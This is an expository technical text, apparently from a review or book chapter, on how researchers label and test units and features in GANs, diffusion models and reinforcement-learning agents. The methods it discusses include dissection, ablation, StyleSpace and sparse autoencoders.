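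To insert doors, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to fixed high values at one position in layer 4 of the church generator. The doors that appeared differed in size, style and orientation, and each suited its building. In 2020 the researchers repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures, with each unit set to its top-1% threshold. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. Sometimes the new door pixels enlarged an existing door.

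To find out where in the network the missing doors were lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the same insertion changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of each unit's values. On average the change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. In their short account of the work, they describe this as later layers vetoing the door. It may be enough to say that the later layers compute the picture from all the values together, and the insertion changes only 20 values at one position. The other 492 values there, and everything at the neighbouring positions, still fit a patch of sky. Bau and colleagues left open how these other values outweigh the door units.

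The label "door unit" describes what a unit does on a wall but not what it does in the sky, and an average causal effect over all positions blends the two. A unit can also affect objects other than the one it is named for. In a kitchen generator, using the window units to add windows also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, reversed this link by changing the weights of a single layer, so that the same intervention on the same units made the reflections dimmer. A unit's effects therefore depend on the layers after it as well as on the unit itself.

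Bau and colleagues also turned the interventions into a painting tool. The user picks a concept, such as "dome", and draws or erases it on a generated picture. In the marked area, the tool activates the 20 units with the highest IoU for that concept, or sets them to zero to erase it. In one example, the user drew a dome over a steeple, and the generator replaced the steeple with a dome that fitted the church. Real photographs are harder to edit because a generator seldom reproduces a given photograph exactly, and the new pixels often clash with the old. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) describes a version that adapts the generator to each photograph.

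### Units that spoil pictures

Some units are associated with visible flaws rather than objects, and ablating them can improve the pictures. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 such units, which people had picked out in about ten minutes. The FID, which measures the distance between 10,000 generated pictures and real photographs, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

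The random baseline makes this one of the cleaner causal results in the work, because it rules out the possibility that any ablation of this size would help. But the improvement was measured on 10,000 pictures in which the flagged units were highly active. These had the most room for improvement, so the result does not apply to the generator's output as a whole.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tried to replace the human inspection. They sorted 2,000 generated pictures by hand into normal and flawed, then trained a classifier to tell flawed pictures, normal pictures and real photographs apart. To outline the flaws, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most influenced a classifier's output. Each unit's score is the average IoU between its active region and these outlines. The method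 is a form of dissection that uses only one concept, "flaw", and replaces the segmentation model with a classifier.

Ablating the 20 best-scoring units of one layer did not repair every flaw. A flaw often involved several units, and the top 20 could miss some of them. In one church picture with a texture error, ablating 15 units chosen by hand fixed the error, but ablating the automatically chosen 20 did not. Ablating more units removed more flaws but also degraded the trees and the building. Tousi and colleagues therefore worked through the first six layers in turn, reducing the activations of the top 20% of units in each rather than setting them to zero. They reduced higher-scoring units more. The table gives the FID (lower is better) of 1,000 flawed pictures per generator before and after each treatment.

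| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, untreated | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| After ablating random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| After ablating the units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| After ablating the units that best match the flaws | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| After the gradual reduction over six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

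The church pictures come close to normal, but the faces hardly improve. People who looked at 500 treated pictures from each generator judged about half to be free of flaws (47% to 55%) and most to be better than before (86% to 96%). As a side effect, some faces lost their glasses along with a flaw in the background, perhaps because the classifier had learned to associate glasses with flawed pictures. If so, the outlines wrongly included the glasses, and the ablation removed what the outlines had marked.

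Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, used no human labels or classifiers. They found that a unit behind a flaw tends to be active for a narrower range of the generator's random inputs than a unit for something normal, such as a mouth. Reducing the activity of the units with the narrowest ranges raised a measure of realism in five of the seven generators they tested, though in one of these only from 1.053 to 1.054. It lowered realism in the Progressive GANs for bedrooms and churches, and they concluded that severe flaws may need more than simple ablation.

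In one well-known case, nearly all faces from the first StyleGAN contained a small round blemish. Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, ablated the unit in an 8-by-8 layer that was most active at the blemish. The blemish moved, and when they ablated the most active unit at the new location, it moved again. They had trained this version without StyleGAN's random noise, so noise could not explain the moves. They traced the blemish to a step that rescales each feature map. If a fraction a of the positions in a map has very high values, the step takes them to about √((1 − a)/a) times the map's typical spread, which is about 10 when a is 1%. The step therefore amplifies small bright spots, whichever unit they start in. Ablation correctly identified the unit that determined where the blemish appeared, but that unit was not the reason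 the picture had a blemish.

### What zero means to the rest of the network

Ablation supports a limited causal claim. If trees disappear when a group of units is set to zero and nothing else in the layer changes, then the units' original values affected the trees in those pictures. However, zero may be an unusual value for a unit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for language models, and the reasoning carries over. They compare a unit's value on two inputs that differ in one respect, a and a′, and place any replacement value v on a scale:

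$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The scale λ runs from +1, the unit's normal value, through 0, the midpoint between the two, to −1, its value on the other input. Suppose a tree unit has the value 2 where there is a tree and 1 where there is none. The midpoint is 1.5, and setting the unit to zero gives λ = 2(1.5 − 0)/(1 − 2) = −3. Zero is then well below the unit's value without a tree, and the unit may never reach it by itself. For a unit whose value is already zero without trees, setting it to zero gives exactly −1. The same ablation can therefore be a much more extreme change for some units than for others.

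Using natural values does not fully solve the problem, because values that each occur naturally may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, the joint values of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1, and the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Combining the first value of one point with the second value of the other gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless cases, in which the later layers ignore the difference, from cases in which the unnatural combination activates pathways that play no part in normal operation and can produce the result a researcher expected for the wrong reason.

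Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the disagreement and two remedies: taking the replacement value from another input, and choosing the value that distorts the calculation least.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, had already tried the first remedy on image generators. They call an intervention faithful if the unaltered generator could have produced the resulting picture. They gave a group of units the values it had in a second picture, rather than zeroing it, and mapped which pixels changed. On faces, units with similar maps fell into three stable groups, for the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the hair group's values between pictures gave one person another's hair with no visible seam.

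The swap is certain to be faithful only if every combination of the two sets of values can occur naturally, a condition that fails in the circle example. It is still a better default than setting the units to zero. Swapping in values from a picture of a second tree shows what kind of tree the units specify, whereas removing a tree requires values from a picture without one.

### Walls behind the trees

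When Bau and colleagues ablated tree units in the church generator, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They concluded that the generator computes more of the building than the picture needs, and saw this as strong evidence that it models a scene's structure and not merely the visible pixels.

This must be partly right. The new picture is f(0, r), where r now stands for all the values that the ablation did not change. Any detail of the wall that varies from picture to picture must come from these values, which were already in layer 4 before the ablation.

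But the values might specify either a wall at that spot or only the visible building to the left and right, which the later layers then extend. The later layers could do this because each convolution mixes neighbouring positions and eleven more layers follow. In the second case, the generator never computes the hidden wall in a normal run and produces one only when the tree values are missing.

Experiments on language models show that later parts of a network can compensate when other parts are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example from a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The model prefers the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Ablating the three components that mainly supply the name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup components compensate.

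Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no repair. In the four models they tested, many later components work against the answer in proportion to the signal from an earlier one. Weakening the earlier signal therefore reduces this opposition too, and harms the answer less than expected. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had effects that varied linearly with it, with 52 working against the answer and 16 supporting it.

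A generator could work the same way. Suppose the building units in layer 4 always push later layers towards "wall", and the tree units push against it. Removing the tree units would then make a wall appear. The signals for that wall would have been present before the removal, but no later layer would have combined them, so the wall would be somewhere between "already computed" and "filled in afterwards".

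Two experiments could decide between these readings. The first is to check whether the wall and window units of layers 5 to 7 are active at the tree's position in the unaltered run. If they are, the generator computes the wall and then covers it. The second is to ablate the tree units and replace the remaining values at the tree's position with values from another church. If the same wall still appears, it came from the surroundings.

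Researchers can also look for hidden content without ablating anything. *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild* (2023) describes a network that takes internal features from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and the outline of an object's visible part, then predicts the object's full outline, including the part behind something else. The features evidently help, but because the network was trained on correct full outlines, it may infer much of the hidden shape itself. An outline also contains far less detail than a wall with windows in it.

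The evidence so far suggests that layer 4 of the church generator contains enough information to complete the part of a building behind a tree, but we don't know whether it does so for every tree.

### Furniture that stays

Bau and colleagues hypothesize that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to include it in nearly every scene of a given type. Chairs define a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so a generator trained on photographs of such rooms would learn to include these objects almost every time. The hypothesis depends on several assumptions.

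The 20 ablated units would have to include most of those that produce the object. This is doubtful for furniture, since dissection found well over 20 table units and sofa units in single layers of other generators. If the conference-room generator has similar numbers for tables and chairs, ablating 20 leaves many in place. The researchers ablated 20 units for every class to make the comparison even, but it is uneven if there are, say, 15 person units and 60 chair units.

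Other units would also have to leave the gap unfilled. They clearly filled it in the case of the StyleGAN blemish, and they may have done so when paintings replaced windows, since something at that position still produced a framed rectangle on the wall.

Finally, an object's survival after ablation would have to show that the object is necessary to the picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* gives a counterexample, a StyleGAN2 generator of churches that had learned to add text like the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures, 64 had text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text removed all of it from the middle but left 6 cases at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left 4 cases and began to distort the churches. The text is plainly optional, since more than 900 of the pictures had none, yet ablation did not remove all of it.

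Bau and colleagues then removed all of the text by changing one layer's weights from W₀ to

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^{\top}$$

where d is a direction in the layer's input and Λ is the change in output that goes with it. The layer treats any input at right angles to d exactly as before. One direction did what 60 units could not, and with little change to the rest of the picture. So an object may resist the ablation of units merely because the generator encodes it along a direction that runs across many of them.

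The two explanations can both be true. An object that appears in nearly every training photograph may get more units for that reason, and then it will be both nearly compulsory and hard to ablate. But how often the generator omits an object is easier to measure directly, by generating 10,000 bedrooms and counting those without a window. A search for other units can use the method from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which measures the effect of removing each component twice, once with the main set in place and once with it gone, and selects the components whose effect grows. In conference rooms, this would mean ablating the 20 chair units and then each of the other 492 in turn, to see which of them the remaining chairs depend on.

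## Units and labels in later image generators

In the Progressive GAN experiments, a unit is a channel with a map of values, and its label is a word from a fixed dictionary. Researchers who studied later generators instead labelled single numbers that control whole channels, directions in the random input, and sparse features at particular steps of a long calculation. They also replaced dictionary words with sentences, and one recent method uses no written labels.

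### Style channels

StyleGAN2 converts its random numbers, z, into an intermediate list of 512 numbers, w, instead of feeding them straight into the convolutional layers. From w it computes a style value for each channel in the network, which sets how strongly that channel's feature map varies. A generator of large face pictures has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control how those maps are converted into colours. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) treated each style value as a unit in *StyleSpace Analysis*.

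A style value applies to the whole picture, so it has no active region to compare with the outline of the hair or the mouth. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated how much each pixel would change if the style value changed slightly. They kept the most sensitive pixels, as many as the region of interest covers, and measured the overlap:

$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^{d}}$$

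G_u is the map of pixel sensitivities for channel u, M_c is the region that a segmentation model assigns to category c, and t is the threshold at which the sensitive pixels cover the same area as that region. With d = 1, the score would be the share of the region that the sensitive pixels cover. The researchers set d to 2 to give small regions more weight, because a large overlap between two small areas means the channel acts precisely. They calculated the score for 1,000 pictures. A channel counted as locally active if the same category had the highest score in most pictures and the next most frequent top category had the highest score in at most half as many.

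This procedure compares the picture with the places that a unit changes, rather than the places where the unit is active, as dissection does. A good match is therefore already evidence of a causal effect, at least for small changes. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) were locally active, compared with 15% in a car generator and 8% in a bedroom generator. Most were in the middle layers, as in the Progressive GANs.

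People don't have a word for every local effect. For each part of a portrait, the researchers judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled something meaningful. Some of these effects are very fine, with separate channels for whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

### Finding the channel for an attribute

Wu and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an attribute such as grey hair to its channel. They collected pictures with the attribute and looked for style values that were both unusual and consistent in them:

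$$\delta_u = \frac{s_u - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}, \qquad \theta_u = \frac{|\mathrm{mean}(\delta_u)|}{\mathrm{sd}(\delta_u)}$$

Here s_u is the style value in one example picture, and μ_u and σ_u are its mean and standard deviation over everything the generator produces. The mean and standard deviation in θ_u are taken over the examples only. Suppose a channel's value in grey-haired portraits is on average 2σ_u above μ_u. Then θ_u is 4 if the standard deviation across those portraits is 0.5σ_u, but only 1 if it is 2σ_u.

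A high θ shows only a correlation, so the researchers changed the top 30 channels for each attribute to see which ones controlled it. Using 1,000 examples per attribute, they found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and for 14 of those 16 the top-ranked channel was a controlling one. For the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", they found no channel that changed the attribute cleanly. In a test on smiles, sideburns and grey hair, they used only 20 pictures and still ranked a known controlling channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided they searched only channels active in the relevant part of the face.

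Wu and colleagues used three existing scores to compare style values with the generator's other internal numbers. Disentanglement is high if each number relates to only one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute relates to only one number. Informativeness measures how accurately all the numbers together predict the attributes. The scores below cover 31 face attributes, measured by image classifiers.

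| Numbers tested | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate list w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The noise space could have meaningful directions despite the low scores for z, because disentanglement and completeness measure single coordinates and miss mixtures of them. The random input follows a normal distribution, which is the same in every direction, so nothing in training favours tying "smile" to one coordinate rather than to a mixture of many.

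A fairer test compares single channels with directions that other researchers had chosen to control the same attributes. Wu and colleagues used two methods that find directions in w. GANSpace finds the main axes of variation and leaves people to work out what each one does, while InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 pictures with the attribute and 10,000 without. The researchers changed the target attribute by the same amount with each method, then measured how much the outputs of classifiers for all the other attributes changed. Single style channels affected the other attributes least for gender, grey hair and lipstick, whereas InterFaceGAN's direction for grey hair also added wrinkles. However, all three attributes have a good single channel, and "young" could not have been tested this way because it has none.

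### Sentences instead of dictionary words

A fixed dictionary has no entry for the shape of an ear, just as it had none for the letterbox bars in the living-room generator. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the dictionary with a method called MILAN, which writes a short description for each unit. It starts from the 15 pictures in which the unit is most active, with everything but the most active regions masked out. The method then looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with this set of regions, E:

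$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is the log of the probability that a person would describe these regions with d. The second is the log of the probability that a person would use d whatever the unit. Subtracting it penalises descriptions that fit almost anything. This also penalised ordinary words like "the" and produced clumsy sentences, so the researchers multiplied the second term by 0.2.

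The weaker penalty can still change which description is chosen. For example, suppose people would describe a set of regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "splashes of water" with probability 0.05, and that across all units these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0005. Without the penalty, "animals" would be chosen. With it, "animals" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.48, so the more specific description is chosen.

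A captioning model estimates p(d | E), and a language model estimates p(d). To train both models, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit. Of these units, 8,736 belong to two versions of BigGAN, a GAN that takes the desired image category as input along with random numbers. For each unit to be labelled, the captioning model proposes up to 50 descriptions, and the formula ranks them.

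The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with people's using BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. When they trained MILAN on 90% of each network's units and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.49 and 0.52 on the two BigGANs, higher than on any of the four classifiers in the same test (0.28 to 0.47). When they trained it only on classifier units, its score on BigGAN fell to 0.34, so the good results on generators depend on training with human descriptions of generator units. For one BigGAN unit, a person wrote "sea life" and MILAN produced "similar color patterns", which is probably true but not very useful.

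MILAN's descriptions are based on where a unit is active, so they do not show whether the unit helps produce what they describe. Hernandez and colleagues used these labels to choose units for ablation, but only in classifiers.

### Names for changes

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) had people describe changes instead of regions. They took a BigGAN picture, moved its random input a fixed distance in some direction to produce a second picture, and asked online workers how the two differed. Labels obtained this way describe, from the start, how moving the input affects the picture.

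A random direction changes too many things at once to describe, so the researchers searched for directions that alter one chosen layer of the generator as little as possible. They repeated the search for different layers, keeping the new directions at right angles to those already found. They collected 5,120 descriptions of 1,280 directions across scenes of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets.

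Most descriptions still mention several changes, such as snow, a bluer sky and darker clouds. To get one direction per word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words in its description. They then solved

$$\min_{\mathbf{E}} \; \lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{E} - \mathbf{D} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{E} \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of D is a direction that people saw. W records which words appear in each description, and E holds the unknown direction for each word. The second term keeps the directions in E short. If "snow" occurs in 30 descriptions along with various other words, its direction in the solution is roughly what the 30 directions described have in common.

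To test the word directions, the researchers showed people a new picture and four altered versions, and asked which version matched the word. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. People chose correctly 66% of the time when the scene was the same kind as the one in which the direction was learned, but only 39% of the time in other kinds of scene. The paper describes the second result as recognition in a majority of cases, which doesn't fit the 39% average. For combinations such as "dark" plus "mountain", people chose correctly 44% of the time in a harder test, where two of the wrong answers contained one of the two words.

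Among the most common words, people recognised colours and other attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% of the time, and geometry, such as "angle" or "larger", 47% of the time. In kitchens, they always recognised "blue" but recognised "table" only 13% of the time. So a word that people use consistently in their descriptions can still get a direction that doesn't produce what the word describes.

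### Layers and steps in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most image generation. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often in 50 steps. At each step, the same network receives the current noisy picture, the step number and the text prompt, and estimates the noise in the picture. Each unit therefore has a new value at every step, so a label has to specify the layer and the step it applies to.

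Every layer of a Progressive GAN must contain the information about every visible tree, but a single layer of a diffusion model need not. Many diffusion models are U-Nets, which compress the picture and then expand it again, with skip connections that carry information around the middle layers. The unfinished picture also carries information from one step to the next. So if researchers can find information about a tree in a middle layer at an early step, they have learned something that the network's structure did not guarantee.

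In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) postponed the problem of handling multiple time steps by choosing SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in a single step. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four of the network's blocks that receive the prompt, using 1.5 million prompts. Their main version has 5,120 features per block, each with a 16-by-16 map. To switch a feature on in part of the picture, they add its direction to the block's output at the corresponding positions.

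To test the features, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, for example one with a pig and one with a bunny. They outlined both animals, picked the features that differed most between the outlined areas, and moved the pig's features into the run that was producing the bunny. A good transfer makes the picture fit the other prompt while changing little else. In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring sparse features did this better than transferring the network's own neurons or the block's whole activity. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. Transferring the whole activity was also highly effective, so the main advantage of features is finer control.

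The blocks seem to have different roles. Most of the features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came from the last of the four blocks, while most of those selected for edits to objects and details came from the third. Switching on the first block's features by hand strongly affected composition, but the test rarely selected them, probably because the paired pictures already had similar compositions.

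### Early, middle and late interventions

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how features change over the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate autoencoders for three blocks at the beginning, middle and end of the process. They labelled the features with a form of dissection in which the list of possible labels isn't fixed in advance. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used a chain of vision models to name and outline the objects in them. A feature was given an object's name if its active region overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.5, so one feature can have several names.

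The researchers then used the labelled features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, the predictions from the middle block had an average IoU of about 0.26. That number is hard to judge alone, because marking the entire picture would score 0.26 on an object that covers 26% of it. The accuracy had nearly stopped rising by the middle of the process.

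Interventions give clearer evidence of when the layout is settled. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening that object's features there and weakening them elsewhere. Separately, they added a style feature, such as one for a cartoon look, across the whole picture.

| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
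| Early | Works, but needs high strength | Changes the layout without adding the style |
| Middle | Fails and distorts the picture | Works and keeps the layout |
| Final | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

The researchers think early interventions need high strength because information leaks around them through the skip connections. Information also leaks through the second pass that the model makes at each step without the prompt. In one middle-stage attempt to move a book, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image turned into another book. At that stage, the "book" features could still change what an existing object became, but they could no longer control where the main objects were.

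The result for early style is less certain than it looks because each stage has its own autoencoder, so no single "cartoon" feature can be tested at all three. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle stage and used the features with the most similar labels at the other stages. The early feature may have failed because style comes later, as they conclude, or because it was a poor match for the middle-stage feature.

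### Following one feature over time

A dictionary that covers all the steps avoids the matching problem, but it can hide when a feature matters. Most of a layer's activity at one step is predictable from the step before, so an autoencoder trained on whole runs spends its features on what merely persists. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, removed the predictable part first:

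$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (\mathbf{W}_i\, \mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i)$$

Here a_i is the layer's activity at the i-th of six sampled steps, and W_i and b_i define the best linear prediction of a_i from the activity at the previous step. The autoencoder receives the activity itself at the first step and, at each later step, the remainder r_i left after subtracting the prediction. Of the resulting features, 64% act mainly at one transition between steps, compared with 4% without the subtraction.

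To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known points in a run. Using the five features that changed most, they could identify the right point in 60% of 1,160 runs. Features trained without the subtraction did no better than chance, 25%. The test shows when a feature enters the process, but Yeung and colleagues leave open what their features mean and what causal role they play.

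Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, which let them track concepts as they passed from one feature to another. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, features in an early block are active first, then fade as other features in a later block take over. In the early block, the average overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the start falls from 0.75 to 0.49 during the run. So "the train feature" is an incomplete description even with a single dictionary.

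One feature can also represent several concepts. Feature 6223 responds to the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, and is 10 to 100 times weaker for the other concepts tested. This might explain some odd results of erasing concepts. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse, a person with much the same outline sometimes appeared, and when they removed a green truck, the green spread into the background.

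Suppressing ten features per block cut the number of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 139 to 1, and the one remaining detection was of a bare foot. This suppression was much stronger than ablation, which subtracts a feature's contribution once. It subtracted roughly five times the contribution of the top-ranked feature, subject to a cap on the total change. The result shows that the features' directions can steer the model away from nudity, but it doesn't show that the model depends on these features to produce it.

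Styles were harder to erase. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened cyberpunk and Van Gogh styles but did not fully remove them. The choice of features also depends on the starting noise. When the noise changed, the sets of ten features selected for the same object had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.525, so about seven of the ten were the same. Lei and Yao therefore average over several starting noises before selecting features.

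### Looking features up instead of naming them

Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net with a uniform stack of layers. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the features they found in such models searchable by text instead of writing a label for each one. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged their positions in the shared space of SigLIP 2, a model that places matching images and text close together. When a user types "red dress", the method returns the feature whose average is closest to the query's position. Subtracting the position of "dress" from the query first helps to find a feature for red rather than one for dresses.

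On 1,000 editing tasks, adding a single retrieved feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference method that could use the internal activity of a run with the desired result. This is a best case, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength that scored highest for each picture. They used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the outcome, so a mistake in that model could raise the score without improving the picture. Subtracting the plain object increased the desired change in every dictionary they tried, but did not consistently protect the rest of the picture. They suggest this is because the patches show what activates a feature, while side effects depend on what its direction adds to the model.

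Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders and found that an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well without producing usable features. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation in a layer while using only 1.5% of its own features, and 0.5% of the features they sampled had enough example patches to look up.

Researchers can avoid scoring models by asking people instead. In *DifFRACT* (2026), annotators compared pictures from FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, before and after the researchers scaled a feature up or down. The annotators answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention they were looking at. In the five experiments with three annotators each, agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

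### Single neurons in diffusion models

These studies all label sparse features, so they reveal little about the network's own neurons. The most direct evidence about neurons is the comparison by Surkov and colleagues. Each block they studied has 51,200 neurons, and transferring the right group of them moved pictures towards the other prompt, though less precisely than transferring sparse features. These neurons can have large negative values as well as large positive ones, so the researchers ranked them by the absolute size of the difference. Ordinary dissection counts only the highest values as active, so it would miss what such a neuron does at large negative values.

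*Cones* (2023) uses the term "concept neuron", which can be misleading, for a small cluster of parameters in the attention layers. Training sets these parameters, and they stay the same from picture to picture, unlike a neuron's activity. Changing the parameters in a cluster makes the model generate a particular subject, and combining the clusters for several subjects can put them all in one picture. A cluster has no activity to compare with a picture, so dissection cannot label it. Researchers name it solely by the effect of changing it.

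## What a unit in an agent can stand for

A label for a unit in an image generator refers to the finished picture. An agent's output is an action, which reveals much less about what a unit stands for. For example, a policy network might control a mouse that gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Suppose the mouse is at a junction, the cheese is down the right-hand corridor, and a unit has a high value. The unit could stand for the fact that cheese is visible on the right, that the right-hand corridor isn't a dead end, that the mouse is turning right, that it is after the cheese, or that it will turn right again three steps later. These are different kinds of concepts, and they all fit the moment equally well.

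### Five kinds of concept

| Kind of concept | Example | Source of the labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something perceived | Cheese is visible on the right | The current observation | Move or hide the cheese and see whether the unit's value changes |
| A condition on the state | The right-hand corridor isn't a dead end | The game's internal record | Change this one fact and nothing else |
| A movement of the body | The mouse is turning right | The body's positions over a short time | Force the unit on and see whether the mouse turns, wherever the cheese is |
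| A goal | The mouse is after the cheese | The agent's choices over many episodes | Change the unit and see whether the agent pursues something else, from many starting points |
| A planned future action | The mouse will turn right in three steps | What the agent does later | Change the unit and see whether the later action changes |

Different labels require observing the agent for different lengths of time. One frame of the game shows whether there is cheese on the right, but a still picture of a walking robot doesn't show whether its leg is rising or falling. Researchers who label units by movement therefore compare the units' activity over time with the robot's motion. To label a plan, they let the agent keep playing, note what it does, and use that to label the earlier moment. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) concerns planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing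 puzzle.

A condition on the state may not be visible, but a program can often compute it from the game's internal record. Goals are the hardest to label because they can't be observed in any single moment. A mouse walking towards the cheese may also be walking towards the corner behind it. Researchers have to infer the goal from what the agent does when the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, so the label is a hypothesis about the agent even before anyone compares it with a unit.

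The wrong test can give a unit the wrong label. Suppose a unit stands for "cheese on the right". Forcing it on will probably make the mouse turn right, so the unit would seem to stand for "turning right". To distinguish between the two labels, researchers need a maze where the route to cheese on the right begins with a left turn. If forcing the unit on now makes the mouse turn left, "turning right" was the wrong label.

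### The agent's behaviour determines the sample

Researchers choose which photographs to show a classifier, but they usually record an agent's states as it plays, so the agent's behaviour determines which states they can compare with its units.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far right. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on the game for about two billion time steps. The agent is always in the centre of the screen and approaches the coin from the left, so the coin never appears in the left half of the screen, and the label "coin on the left" can't be tested on recordings of its play. The recordings also contain few accidents. Buzzsaws end only 0.37% of levels, and accidents become rarer as the agent gets better at the game.

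Forcing a unit on for a whole episode can also change the sample of states, because the agent may end up somewhere it would not normally go. An average over the episode then mixes the unit's direct effect with the effects of being in a different place. Researchers can better isolate the direct effect by holding the state fixed and measuring how the intervention changes the probability of each action there. This is simple if the network has no memory and researchers can put the agent anywhere in the game. It is harder if the network has memory, because its activity then also depends on how the agent reached that state.

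Longer recordings don't help when two things always occur together. If a coin and a long wall come into view at the same moments in every level, the concepts c₁ (coin) and c₂ (wall) have the same set of moments L, and

$$L_{c_1} = L_{c_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{IoU}_{u,c_1} = \mathrm{IoU}_{u,c_2} \quad \text{for every unit } u$$

No threshold and no amount of data can break this tie. Training can't break it either, as Hilton and colleagues illustrate with the value function, which here estimates the chance of completing the level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could compute the rise as

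$$\Delta V = a \cdot \mathrm{coin} + b \cdot \mathrm{wall}, \qquad a + b = 2$$

where "coin" and "wall" are 1 when the thing is in view and 0 otherwise. Training determines only the sum, so 1 and 1 work as well as 3 and −1. In the second case, the wall would seem to be bad news. Hilton and colleagues suspect that ties like this explain some odd results, such as a buzzsaw that raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next.

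### CoinRun's coin

Hilton and colleagues found most of their interpretable directions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They calculated how much each channel, at each position on the screen, raised or lowered the value function. They then reduced the channels to a few directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many observations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Most of these directions were close to single channels. The researchers looked at the parts of the screen where each direction was most active and gave the directions labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

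Even the coin direction responds to more than coins, as it is also strongly active at a small square in the top left corner when that square is white. The game paints this square to show the agent's horizontal speed, and white means that the agent is moving right at full speed.
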